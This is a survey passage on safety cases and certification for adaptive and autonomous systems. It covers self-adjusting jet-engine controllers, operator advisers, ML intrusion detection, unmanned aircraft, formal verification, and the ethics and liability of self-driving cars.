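Most of the testing was in simulation, with fewer trials on laboratory robots, and the failure analysis left out radio noise and other outside disturbances. The researchers were specifying the swarm's behaviour in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what must always or eventually happen, and hoped to use it to prove that behaviour as well. They said the field was a long way from having a complete set of tools. They also suggested that robots could recognise and isolate a partly failed neighbour, somewhat as an immune system does. That would need its own safety argument, since a faulty robot might isolate healthy ones.

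### An aero-engine that changes its own limits

A jet engine has to keep running as its parts wear, so a controller that adapts would be useful. *Using fuzzy self-organising maps for safety critical systems* (Kurd and Kelly, 2007) describes a neural network with built-in constraints. Engineers could express the network's behaviour in meaningful terms and argue about it for certification. In related work on engines, Kurd and Kelly let a network learn during operation, but only within limits that engineers had already derived from a hazard analysis.

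At the 2009 conference, Kurd, Kelly and colleagues asked what should happen when the limits themselves become wrong, in *Towards establishing a self-management architecture for dynamic risk management*. The details here come from a fuller account that the same five researchers gave that September in *Establishing a Framework for Dynamic Risk Management in ‘Intelligent’ Aero-Engine Control*.

One of the main hazards in a jet engine is surge, a violent disturbance of the airflow that can cause a loss of thrust or destroy the engine. Engineers keep the engine a certain distance from surge, called the surge margin. In the sister paper's example, the limits in normal flight are a surge margin of 6.6% and a turbine blade temperature of 813 °C. If the aircraft is about to hit something, those limits could prevent it from climbing away, so the researchers allowed a margin of 1% and a temperature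 of 1,730 °C in that case, which may damage the engine but could save the aircraft.

Their proposed system would work roughly like this:

1. It senses temperatures, shaft speeds, the health of components, outside conditions and the current goal, such as avoiding a collision. From these it estimates the risk of each known hazard, now and in the near future.
2. It ranks the risks and writes a safety policy, which sets temporary limits and says which controllers must meet them. In a collision, the policy might put thrust first and cut the surge margin to 0.5%.
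3. It searches for new control rules. It may change how the controllers set the fuel flow, the angle of the inlet guide vanes and the opening of the exhaust nozzle. The search uses a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly varies and recombines the better candidates, and starts from a catalogue of solutions to similar problems.
4. It runs each candidate on a detailed model of the engine and rejects any that the model predicts would be too dangerous.
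5. It switches gradually to the accepted rules, since a sudden jump in the nozzle setting could itself break something.
6. It gives each plan a limited life, and starts again if conditions change.

Several things limit the changes. Engineers compile the list of hazards before the engine enters service, and the safety argument covers only conditions they have foreseen. Kurd and colleagues distinguished an unexpected condition from an unknown one. An overheated blade is unexpected in a well-maintained engine, but engineers can imagine it and prepare for it. Every set of rules must also avoid certain failures, such as sudden jumps in output, in all conditions.

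A simpler option would be to approve several complete sets of control rules in advance and let the engine switch between them. The researchers thought this too rigid because the real situation may fall between the prepared cases. Their concern is reasonable, since ten faults that can each be present or absent already make 1,024 combinations, without counting differences in severity. But reviewers could read and test each fixed set before approving it, while the proposed system might produce rules in an emergency that no person has seen.

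The safety of those rules depends mainly on the engine model in step 4. The researchers recognised that a small change in the engine could make the model wrong, and suggested using machine learning to keep the model up to date. This largely brings back Winfield's problem, because the part that checks the learning controller would itself be learning. A safety case would need separate evidence that the updated model was still accurate, including in emergencies for which it had little or no data. It would also need evidence that the search finds an answer before the blade breaks or the aircraft crashes.

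Kurd and colleagues used a computer model of a Rolls-Royce engine to illustrate how candidates are accepted or rejected. They said that much work remained, including showing that automatically written safety policies were sound. The paper is best read as a list of what someone would have to prove before certifying such an engine.

Two of the five continued this line of research. *Engineering Trustworthy Self-Adaptive Software with Dynamic Assurance Cases* (Calinescu, Weyns, Kelly and colleagues, 2017) presented a general method for software that changes its own structure and settings. According to *Architecting Trustworthy Self-adaptive Systems* (2019), a tutorial proposal on the method, every change comes with a new version of the assurance case, which combines evidence from development with checks the software makes while running. This answers the complaint that the old approval no longer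 applies, provided the authority will approve the procedure for making changes instead of each result.

The commercial argument for such work is that fixed limits have to suit the worst case. Weiss and Trapp said in *Towards Dynamic Safety Management for Autonomous Systems* (2019) that established methods would require worst-case assumptions too strict for autonomous systems to be developed at reasonable cost.

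### Advice for human operators

A more cautious design lets the computer assess the risk and leaves the decision to a person. In *Towards a safety case for runtime risk and uncertainty management* (2013), Eastwood, Kelly and colleagues considered systems that help operators diagnose faults and judge risk, modelled on those doctors already use. They noted that even expert operators sometimes misread a situation or make poor decisions. Advice from such a system could help, but the system would then need its own safety case, and they suggested an initial structure for one.

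A reactor operator might see a pressure of 10 bar when the safe limit is 12. If the sensor has drifted, the true pressure might be anywhere from 8 to 13 bar. An adviser that reports this range gives the operator a reason to reduce the feed. Reporting only "10 bar, normal" would falsely reassure the operator. The adviser's safety case would therefore have to show that both the diagnosis and the stated uncertainty are correct.

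It would also have to cover how operators use the advice. If they misjudge one situation in 50 and the adviser is wrong in one in 200, always following it cuts the errors to a quarter. But the adviser's errors then reach the plant unchecked, so calling it "advisory" no longer justifies a lower standard of evidence. If operators ignore the adviser because it has been wrong before, it gives no protection.

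### Detecting attacks with machine learning

The 2018 conference included *On the Use of Machine Learning to Detect Cybersecurity Incidents*, a 19-minute talk on using machine learning to protect critical systems. According to its abstract, the speakers surveyed research and projects on detecting and acting on unusual activity in industrial control systems and similar settings, and pointed out gaps and limitations. They also drafted an architecture that would use machine learning to improve both safety and security, and compared how developers usually build machine learning systems with how they build safety-critical ones. The abstract gives no detection rates or test results, so it does not show that the architecture worked.

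False alarms are a basic difficulty for any such detector because attacks are rare. Suppose a plant's network produces a million events a day, ten of which belong to an attack, and a detector catches 99% of the attack events but wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones.

| Events | Number per day | Alarms per day |
|---|---|---|
| Part of an attack | 10 | about 10 |
| Harmless | 999,990 | about 1,000 |

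Only about one alarm in 100 is real. If each takes five minutes to check, the plant needs more than ten people working eight-hour shifts to check them all. Detecting the 1% of attack events that are still missed would hardly change this. Cutting the false alarm rate to one in 100,000 harmless events would leave about ten false alarms a day, and roughly half of all alarms would be real.

If the detector acts on its own, a false alarm might cut off a pump or the operator's display instead of just wasting an analyst's time. A detector that keeps learning what normal traffic looks like may also accept an attack as normal if the attacker changes the traffic slowly enough. Both risks are further reasons to keep the safety function separate.

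### Later work and standards

Learning systems remained a small subject in the series. No title in the IET contents list for 2008 includes machine learning or neural networks, and the 2010 list has only one that does, for a paper on models of vehicles hitting poles. No known paper or talk in the series dealt with large language models or general-purpose AI. The last known printed volume appeared in 2017, the year researchers published the transformer, the network design used in most of today's language models.

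The existing standards offered little guidance on using AI in safety functions. IEC 61508 advises against using AI to correct faults at SIL 2 and above, and against software that reconfigures itself while running. Aircraft engines have their own rules, but the 2009 engine proposal would have involved both techniques.

*Functional safety and artificial intelligence*, an IET webinar held in December 2020, dealt with an attempt to fill the gap. That April, the IEC committee responsible for IEC 61508 and the international committee on AI standards had agreed to write a joint technical report, which came out in January 2024 as ISO/IEC TR 5469. The report sorts AI technology into three classes: technology that developers can handle under existing safety standards, technology that needs extra measures, and technology for which no known measures are enough. A technical report gives guidance and sets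 no requirements, so nobody can certify a product against it. The committees then worked on ISO/IEC TS 22440, a technical specification meant to contain requirements.

The IET published its own guidance, *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024). Its online summary, *Artificial intelligence and functional safety*, defines AI as software used to solve problems "that it was not specifically programmed for" and organises the subject under ten headings, including data. It also describes current technology as only relatively low-level narrow AI, which is no longer true.

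Researchers at the University of York have developed AMLAS, a practical method for making safety cases for machine learning. The university reports that a partnership led by NHS Digital has applied the guidance, as has a team developing small satellites to detect wildfires. In *The Safety of Autonomy*, McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues argue that engineers can keep existing safety processes for autonomous systems but must add to them, especially where machine learning handles perception or decisions.

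## Certifying autonomous vehicles and aircraft

The safety rules for aircraft and road vehicles assume that a trained person is in charge. Authorities approve the machine, license the person, and can punish that person for flying or driving badly. *Safety and Certification of Unmanned Air Systems* (Patchett, Jump and Fisher, 2015) described two sets of rules for unmanned aircraft. "Safe to fly" rules cover the aircraft's design, and "flown safely" rules cover its operating procedures.

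The "flown safely" rules depend heavily on a pilot who notices trouble, judges what matters and takes responsibility for the result. If software makes the pilot's decisions, something else has to do those jobs. McDermid and colleagues give the example of a machine with the goal of driving from York to London, which has to work out the details of the journey itself. They think the most fundamental safety problem is that the machine makes those decisions without people's understanding of the world.

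### Unmanned aircraft among other traffic

The IET's first conference, in 2006, included a paper by Alan Simpson and Joanne Stoker on flying unmanned aircraft in airspace shared with other traffic. Their *Functional Hazard Assessment/Preliminary System Safety Assessment (FHA/PSSA) Report for Military UAV* (Stoker and Simpson, 2005) had assessed the safety of draft rules for military unmanned aircraft from Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation. According to FlightGlobal, the draft required unmanned aircraft to keep at least the same distance from other traffic as manned ones where air traffic control was responsible for avoiding collisions.

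Much airspace has no controller keeping aircraft apart, so pilots there avoid collisions by looking out of the window. Suppose an unmanned aircraft and a manned one approach head-on at 120 knots each. They close at about 123 metres a second, so if a camera on the unmanned aircraft detects the other at 2 km, about 16 seconds remain before they collide. The picture might take one second to reach an operator on the ground, who needs ten seconds to recognise the danger and decide what to do. If the command takes another second to return, about four seconds are left for the turn. If the radio link fails, the unmanned aircraft has to detect the danger and turn without the operator.

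In *UAS Safety in Non-segregated Airspace* (2009), Simpson, Brennan and Stoker discussed how to argue rigorously, from the viewpoint of air traffic management, that unmanned aircraft can safely share airspace with other traffic. They drew on several safety assessments of real proposals. They expected unmanned aircraft to become part of everyday air traffic, perhaps within a few years. This was too optimistic, as the Civil Aviation Authority (CAA) was still choosing projects to test drones flown beyond their operators' sight in August 2024.

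### What people still do

"Unmanned" aircraft still need many people. Alexander, Herbert and Kelly (2009), in *The Role of the Human in an Autonomous System*, listed seven things people do for or around an autonomous system:

- step in when something goes wrong
- perform tasks that engineers cannot automate
- use general judgement where procedures do not fit the situation
- pass information between the machine and other people
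- maintain the machine
- share roads or airspace with it
- recover it when it breaks down

A safety analysis that left out any of these would miss part of the risk. A British Army officer died in Afghanistan while trying to recover a downed unmanned aircraft, and an analysis that ended with the crash would not have covered that death. Sharing space also limits what the machine may do. A car on an empty road can safely use either side, but on a busy road everyone has to keep to the same one. Alexander and colleagues concluded that an autonomous system can be too clever and flexible to be safe, because the people around it cannot predict what it will do.

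Their account of general judgement is dated. In 2009 they could say that most new techniques gave a machine one narrow ability, such as recognising objects, and that research was nowhere near general intelligence. General-purpose AI models now handle loosely worded instructions on a wide range of subjects. A safety case can therefore no longer assume that only a person can deal with an instruction nobody planned for, although this does not show that such a model could fly an aircraft safely.

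The researchers were most doubtful about using a person as a safety function, someone who watches and steps in during an emergency. They warned against "the operator will prevent that" as an answer to every hazard. Nuclear and chemical plants already had what the researchers called the control-room problem, in which operators struggle to stay alert through long quiet periods and then suddenly have to act without enough understanding or practice. Operators get less practice as the machine becomes more reliable. If an aircraft needs help once in 1,000 hours, an operator who watches it for 1,700 hours a year will face fewer than two emergencies a year.

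Cook (2015) gave a 56-minute keynote on a closely related subject, *Autonomous systems and situational awareness*, in Bristol on 22 October 2015. Situational awareness is knowing what is happening, what it means and what is likely to happen next. Cook was a psychologist at the University of Abertay who had worked on military command systems and automation. According to his speaker biography, he supported autonomous systems but believed that collaboration between people and machines was the critical stage of development at the time. This is close to the way of working the 2009 researchers hoped for, which would keep operators continuously involved so that they gained the necessary skills and stayed awake.

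Removing the crew does reduce one risk, but Alexander and colleagues noticed that engineers were tempted to count this benefit several times. Suppose each crash of a manned aircraft kills its crew of two and, on average, 0.1 people on the ground. Without a crew, the same aircraft could crash 21 times as often and kill no more people (2.1 / 0.1 = 21). A developer who uses all of that allowance on a cheaper engine has none left for less carefully developed software. Over a city, where each crash might kill one person on the ground, the aircraft could crash only three times as often.

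As a practical starting point, the researchers proposed treating the machine, its controls and one responsible operator as a single "Combined Autonomous System". From outside, this system should behave like a manned aircraft, so it can have the same top-level safety requirements. The approach also suits air forces and civil aviation, which expect one person to be in charge. But the researchers recognised the danger of putting all the blame on someone who may have had no realistic chance of preventing the accident. They preferred to model the people and machines together as one system, with responsibilities for each, though they knew of no textbook that taught beginners how.

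### Proving the decision rules

If the operator cannot be relied on to correct bad decisions, engineers need strong evidence that the software makes good ones. Tudor and O'Halloran (2013), in *Certification of autonomous systems*, tried to make that evidence cheaper. They worked for the British company D-RisQ on a project funded by the Technology Strategy Board, then the government's innovation agency. They wanted to automate both the validation of a system's design and the verification that its software implements the design. For a boat that steers itself, the process might look like this:

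1. Engineers write a rule precisely. If a vessel is approaching from the right on a collision course, for example, the boat must slow down or pass behind it.
2. They describe the boat's design as a set of modes, such as "cruise", "give way" and "return home", with the conditions for changing between them.
3. A tool checks whether any sequence of events in the design breaks the rule. It might find that after losing its radio link the boat heads straight home and ignores other vessels.
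4. The engineers correct the design and produce the program. Another check establishes that the program does what the design requires.

Webster, Fisher and colleagues had used a similar method in 2011 in *Formal Methods for the Certification of Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, a paper published outside the IET series. They modelled a basic control system for an unmanned aircraft and checked it against some of the CAA's Rules of the Air with SPIN, a program that searches through the states a model can reach. A model with six flight phases, five possible positions for other traffic, and a radio link and a sensor that each either work or fail has at most 6 × 5 × 2 × 2 = 120 states. SPIN can check all of them, whereas tests might miss a state that breaks a rule.

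Nobody can list every possible camera image in the same way, so it helps to keep the decision rules separate from the software that recognises objects. The proof can then show that the boat gives way whenever it detects a vessel on the right, but engineers need other evidence of how often it fails to detect one.

Tudor and O'Halloran aimed to satisfy the strictest requirements of any industry, such as level A of DO-178C, the standard for aircraft software. Level A applies where a failure could be catastrophic. They chose a maritime example because they could not afford a demonstration in the air, and expected the important parts to transfer easily to other fields. The checking tools probably transfer, but the safety argument transfers less well, because a boat can often stop when the safe course of action is unclear, while an aeroplane has to keep flying.

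An aviation authority can accept some of this evidence. A supplement to DO-178C published in 2011 explains how mathematical proofs can replace certain tests. The developer must also show that the proof tool is trustworthy, because a faulty tool could approve a faulty program. But DO-178C covers whether software meets its requirements, and does not establish that a list of requirements can replace a pilot's judgement. The evidence therefore supports the claim that an aircraft is safe to fly much better than the claim that it will be flown safely.

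Regulators were still working out how to certify autonomous systems in 2020, when *Towards a Framework for Certification* proposed a roadmap towards regulatory guidelines. The paper set out challenges for researchers, engineers and regulators, and included case studies from seven fields. More recent work has given developers standard argument structures to fill in. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues, 2021) provides a set written for the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory, covering autonomous systems that include machine learning. The University of York's *SACE* guidance also provides argument patterns for autonomous systems in complex environments, and describes the assurance work needed to support them.

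### Sharing risk between passengers and pedestrians

Papers on road vehicles appeared in the series later than papers on aircraft. In *Autonomy lessons learned from the aerospace industry pertinent to the automotive industry*, Spencer and Durston (2015) applied experience from military aviation to autonomous road vehicles. A 2017 paper discussed whether a safety case could also cover the ethics of a self-driving car.

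*A Safety-Case Approach to Ethical Considerations for Autonomous Vehicles* (Menon and Alexander, 2017) focuses more on ordinary driving than on the trolley problem, where public debate had concentrated. In the trolley problem, a vehicle cannot avoid a collision and has to hit one group of people or another. In ordinary driving, a car that keeps nearer to a small car than to a truck protects its own passengers, because hitting the small car would hurt them less, but it puts the people in the small car at greater risk. Developers choose between these risks long before any collision. AI Futures' *Ethical Crashing and Safety Requirements of Autonomous Vehicles* makes the related argument that the debate should move from crash choices to the safety requirements people should demand.

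Several designs may meet the ALARP test but divide the risk differently. Suppose a developer can make a car brake whenever its sensors might have detected a pedestrian, or only when the detection is more certain. Early braking protects pedestrians, but false alarms injure passengers through sudden stops and rear-end collisions. The invented figures below are serious injuries per 100 million km. Assume that neither design can reasonably be made safer.

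| | Passengers | Pedestrians | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human drivers | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| Early braking | 12 | 3 | 15 |
| Late braking | 5 | 10 | 15 |

Both designs halve the total number of injuries. Menon and Alexander described the choice between them using "risk profiles", which are policies for balancing risks. "Fairness in improvement" aims to reduce each risk by a similar amount. It favours early braking, which prevents eight injuries to passengers and seven to pedestrians, whereas late braking gives pedestrians no benefit. "Fairness in outcome" aims to leave everyone with a similar level of risk. It favours late braking, which leaves 5 passenger and 10 pedestrian injuries, a smaller gap than the 12 and 3 left by early braking.

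The 2017 paper's top claim is that the vehicle's behaviour is ethically appropriate for its proposed use. Three narrower claims, labelled A0, B0 and C0, support it. A developer who chose early braking might fill them in as follows.

| Claim | Argument | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A0: The engineers followed proper professional ethics | They kept to a code of conduct and reported bad results as well as good ones | Audit records, including night tests in which the car missed pedestrians |
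| B0: The specified behaviour fits the law and local norms | Pedestrians should gain about as much as passengers | Legal documents and records of a public consultation |
| C0: The car follows the specification closely enough | The braking setting reduces injuries by eight and seven | Design requirements, simulations, track tests and an explanation of any gaps |

The claims about the engineers and the finished car work much like those in an ordinary safety case. An auditor can look for hidden test results, and a tester can check the braking. B0 is harder to support. If 60% of residents in the consultation prefer early braking and 40% prefer late braking, the developer knows what most residents want, but the result does not show that the 40% are wrong. Most residents of another town might prefer late braking, and the same test-track evidence would then support the opposite conclusion.

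Menon and Alexander replied that ethics, like safety, is a "limit concept", meaning that no system can be perfectly ethical, just as none can be perfectly safe. Developers should compare the car's behaviour with the specified ethics and reduce the gaps as far as is reasonably practicable. This works only if people agree on the specification, because what one group sees as a gap may be what another group wants.

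The journal version, *A safety-case approach to the ethics of autonomous vehicles* (Menon and Alexander, 2019), is clearer about the method's limits. It assumes compliance with human rights law but recommends no other ethical principles. Developers choose the principles, justify them, turn them into requirements and check the result. They monitor the car after release, and if it starts to behave in ways that conflict with the ethics requirements, they return to working out which norms apply.

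The paper adapted four principles from defence software safety, which match the first four in the York list described earlier. It left out the principle about confidence, saying this had no immediate counterpart in ethics, and suggested further work on it. This is the main weakness in the comparison. More testing can make an engineer more confident that a car brakes in time, but it is unclear what evidence should make anyone more confident that one division of risk is fair.

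Menon and Alexander also wanted developers to publish their choices. If a car puts its passengers' safety ahead of pedestrians', both groups should know, because people cannot give informed consent to a risk they haven't been told about. Publication would be an improvement, though it does not amount to consent. A passenger can refuse to ride, but a pedestrian can avoid the car only by staying off the street. They acknowledged that pedestrians have never explicitly consented to the risk from human drivers either.

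Their concern applies even when self-driving cars save many lives. They cited a RAND estimate that introducing the cars when they are slightly safer than human drivers, rather than following a more cautious policy, could prevent 500,000 deaths over fifty years. They objected that this total does not show whose risk falls and whose rises.

An ethics case can therefore record a value judgement and show whether the car follows it, but cannot prove that the judgement is right. The 2017 top claim, that the behaviour is "ethically appropriate", goes further than the evidence. A more accurate claim would be that the behaviour follows principles the developer has published and justified. Menon and Alexander left a working case study to future research, so neither paper shows how well the method performs on a real vehicle.

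### Who is responsible for a failure

When a person drives badly, a court can ask whether that person took reasonable care. Counsel's *AI new frontiers in clinical negligence*, which is about medicine, points out that negligence law assumes people are fallible. Machines do not get tired and can process information much faster than people, so it is unclear what standard they should meet.

Suppose a child runs into the road in front of a car travelling at 30 mph. If a driver takes 1.5 seconds to react, the car travels about 20 metres before braking. If a computer reacts in 0.2 seconds, as designed, the car travels less than 3 metres. If a fault slows the computer's reaction to one second, the car travels 13 metres before braking and hits the child. The computer has still reacted faster than the driver would have, but much more slowly than it should. Developers make their decisions calmly and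 in advance, while a driver has only a moment, and Menon and Alexander gave this as a reason to expect more of developers.

An injured person may also struggle to show who was negligent, because the fault could lie with the sensor maker, the software developer or the company operating the car. In Britain, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 now avoids part of this problem by requiring the insurer to compensate people injured in an accident caused by an insured vehicle driving itself. The insurer can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault.

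Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, every authorised self-driving vehicle must have an authorised self-driving entity, usually its manufacturer or software developer, which is responsible for how the vehicle drives. The person in the driving seat becomes a "user-in-charge" and generally cannot be prosecuted for the way the vehicle drives itself. That person remains responsible for matters such as insurance, and for driving once the vehicle has signalled them to take over and they have had enough time to do so. On journeys without a user-in-charge, a licensed operator is responsible for tasks such as dealing with breakdowns. Companies and their managers can commit a criminal offence by withholding safety information from regulators or giving them false information.

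The Act also deals with part of the control-room problem. A vehicle does not count as driving itself if someone has to monitor it or the road to be ready to step in immediately. A manufacturer therefore cannot sell a car as self-driving and rely on constant supervision to make it safe. Users may still be out of practice, however, when the car prompts them to take over.

Under the Act, ministers must set safety principles that aim for self-driving vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. In June 2025 the Department for Transport said it planned to bring the Act fully into force in the second half of 2027 and to allow small commercial pilot schemes without a safety driver from spring 2026.
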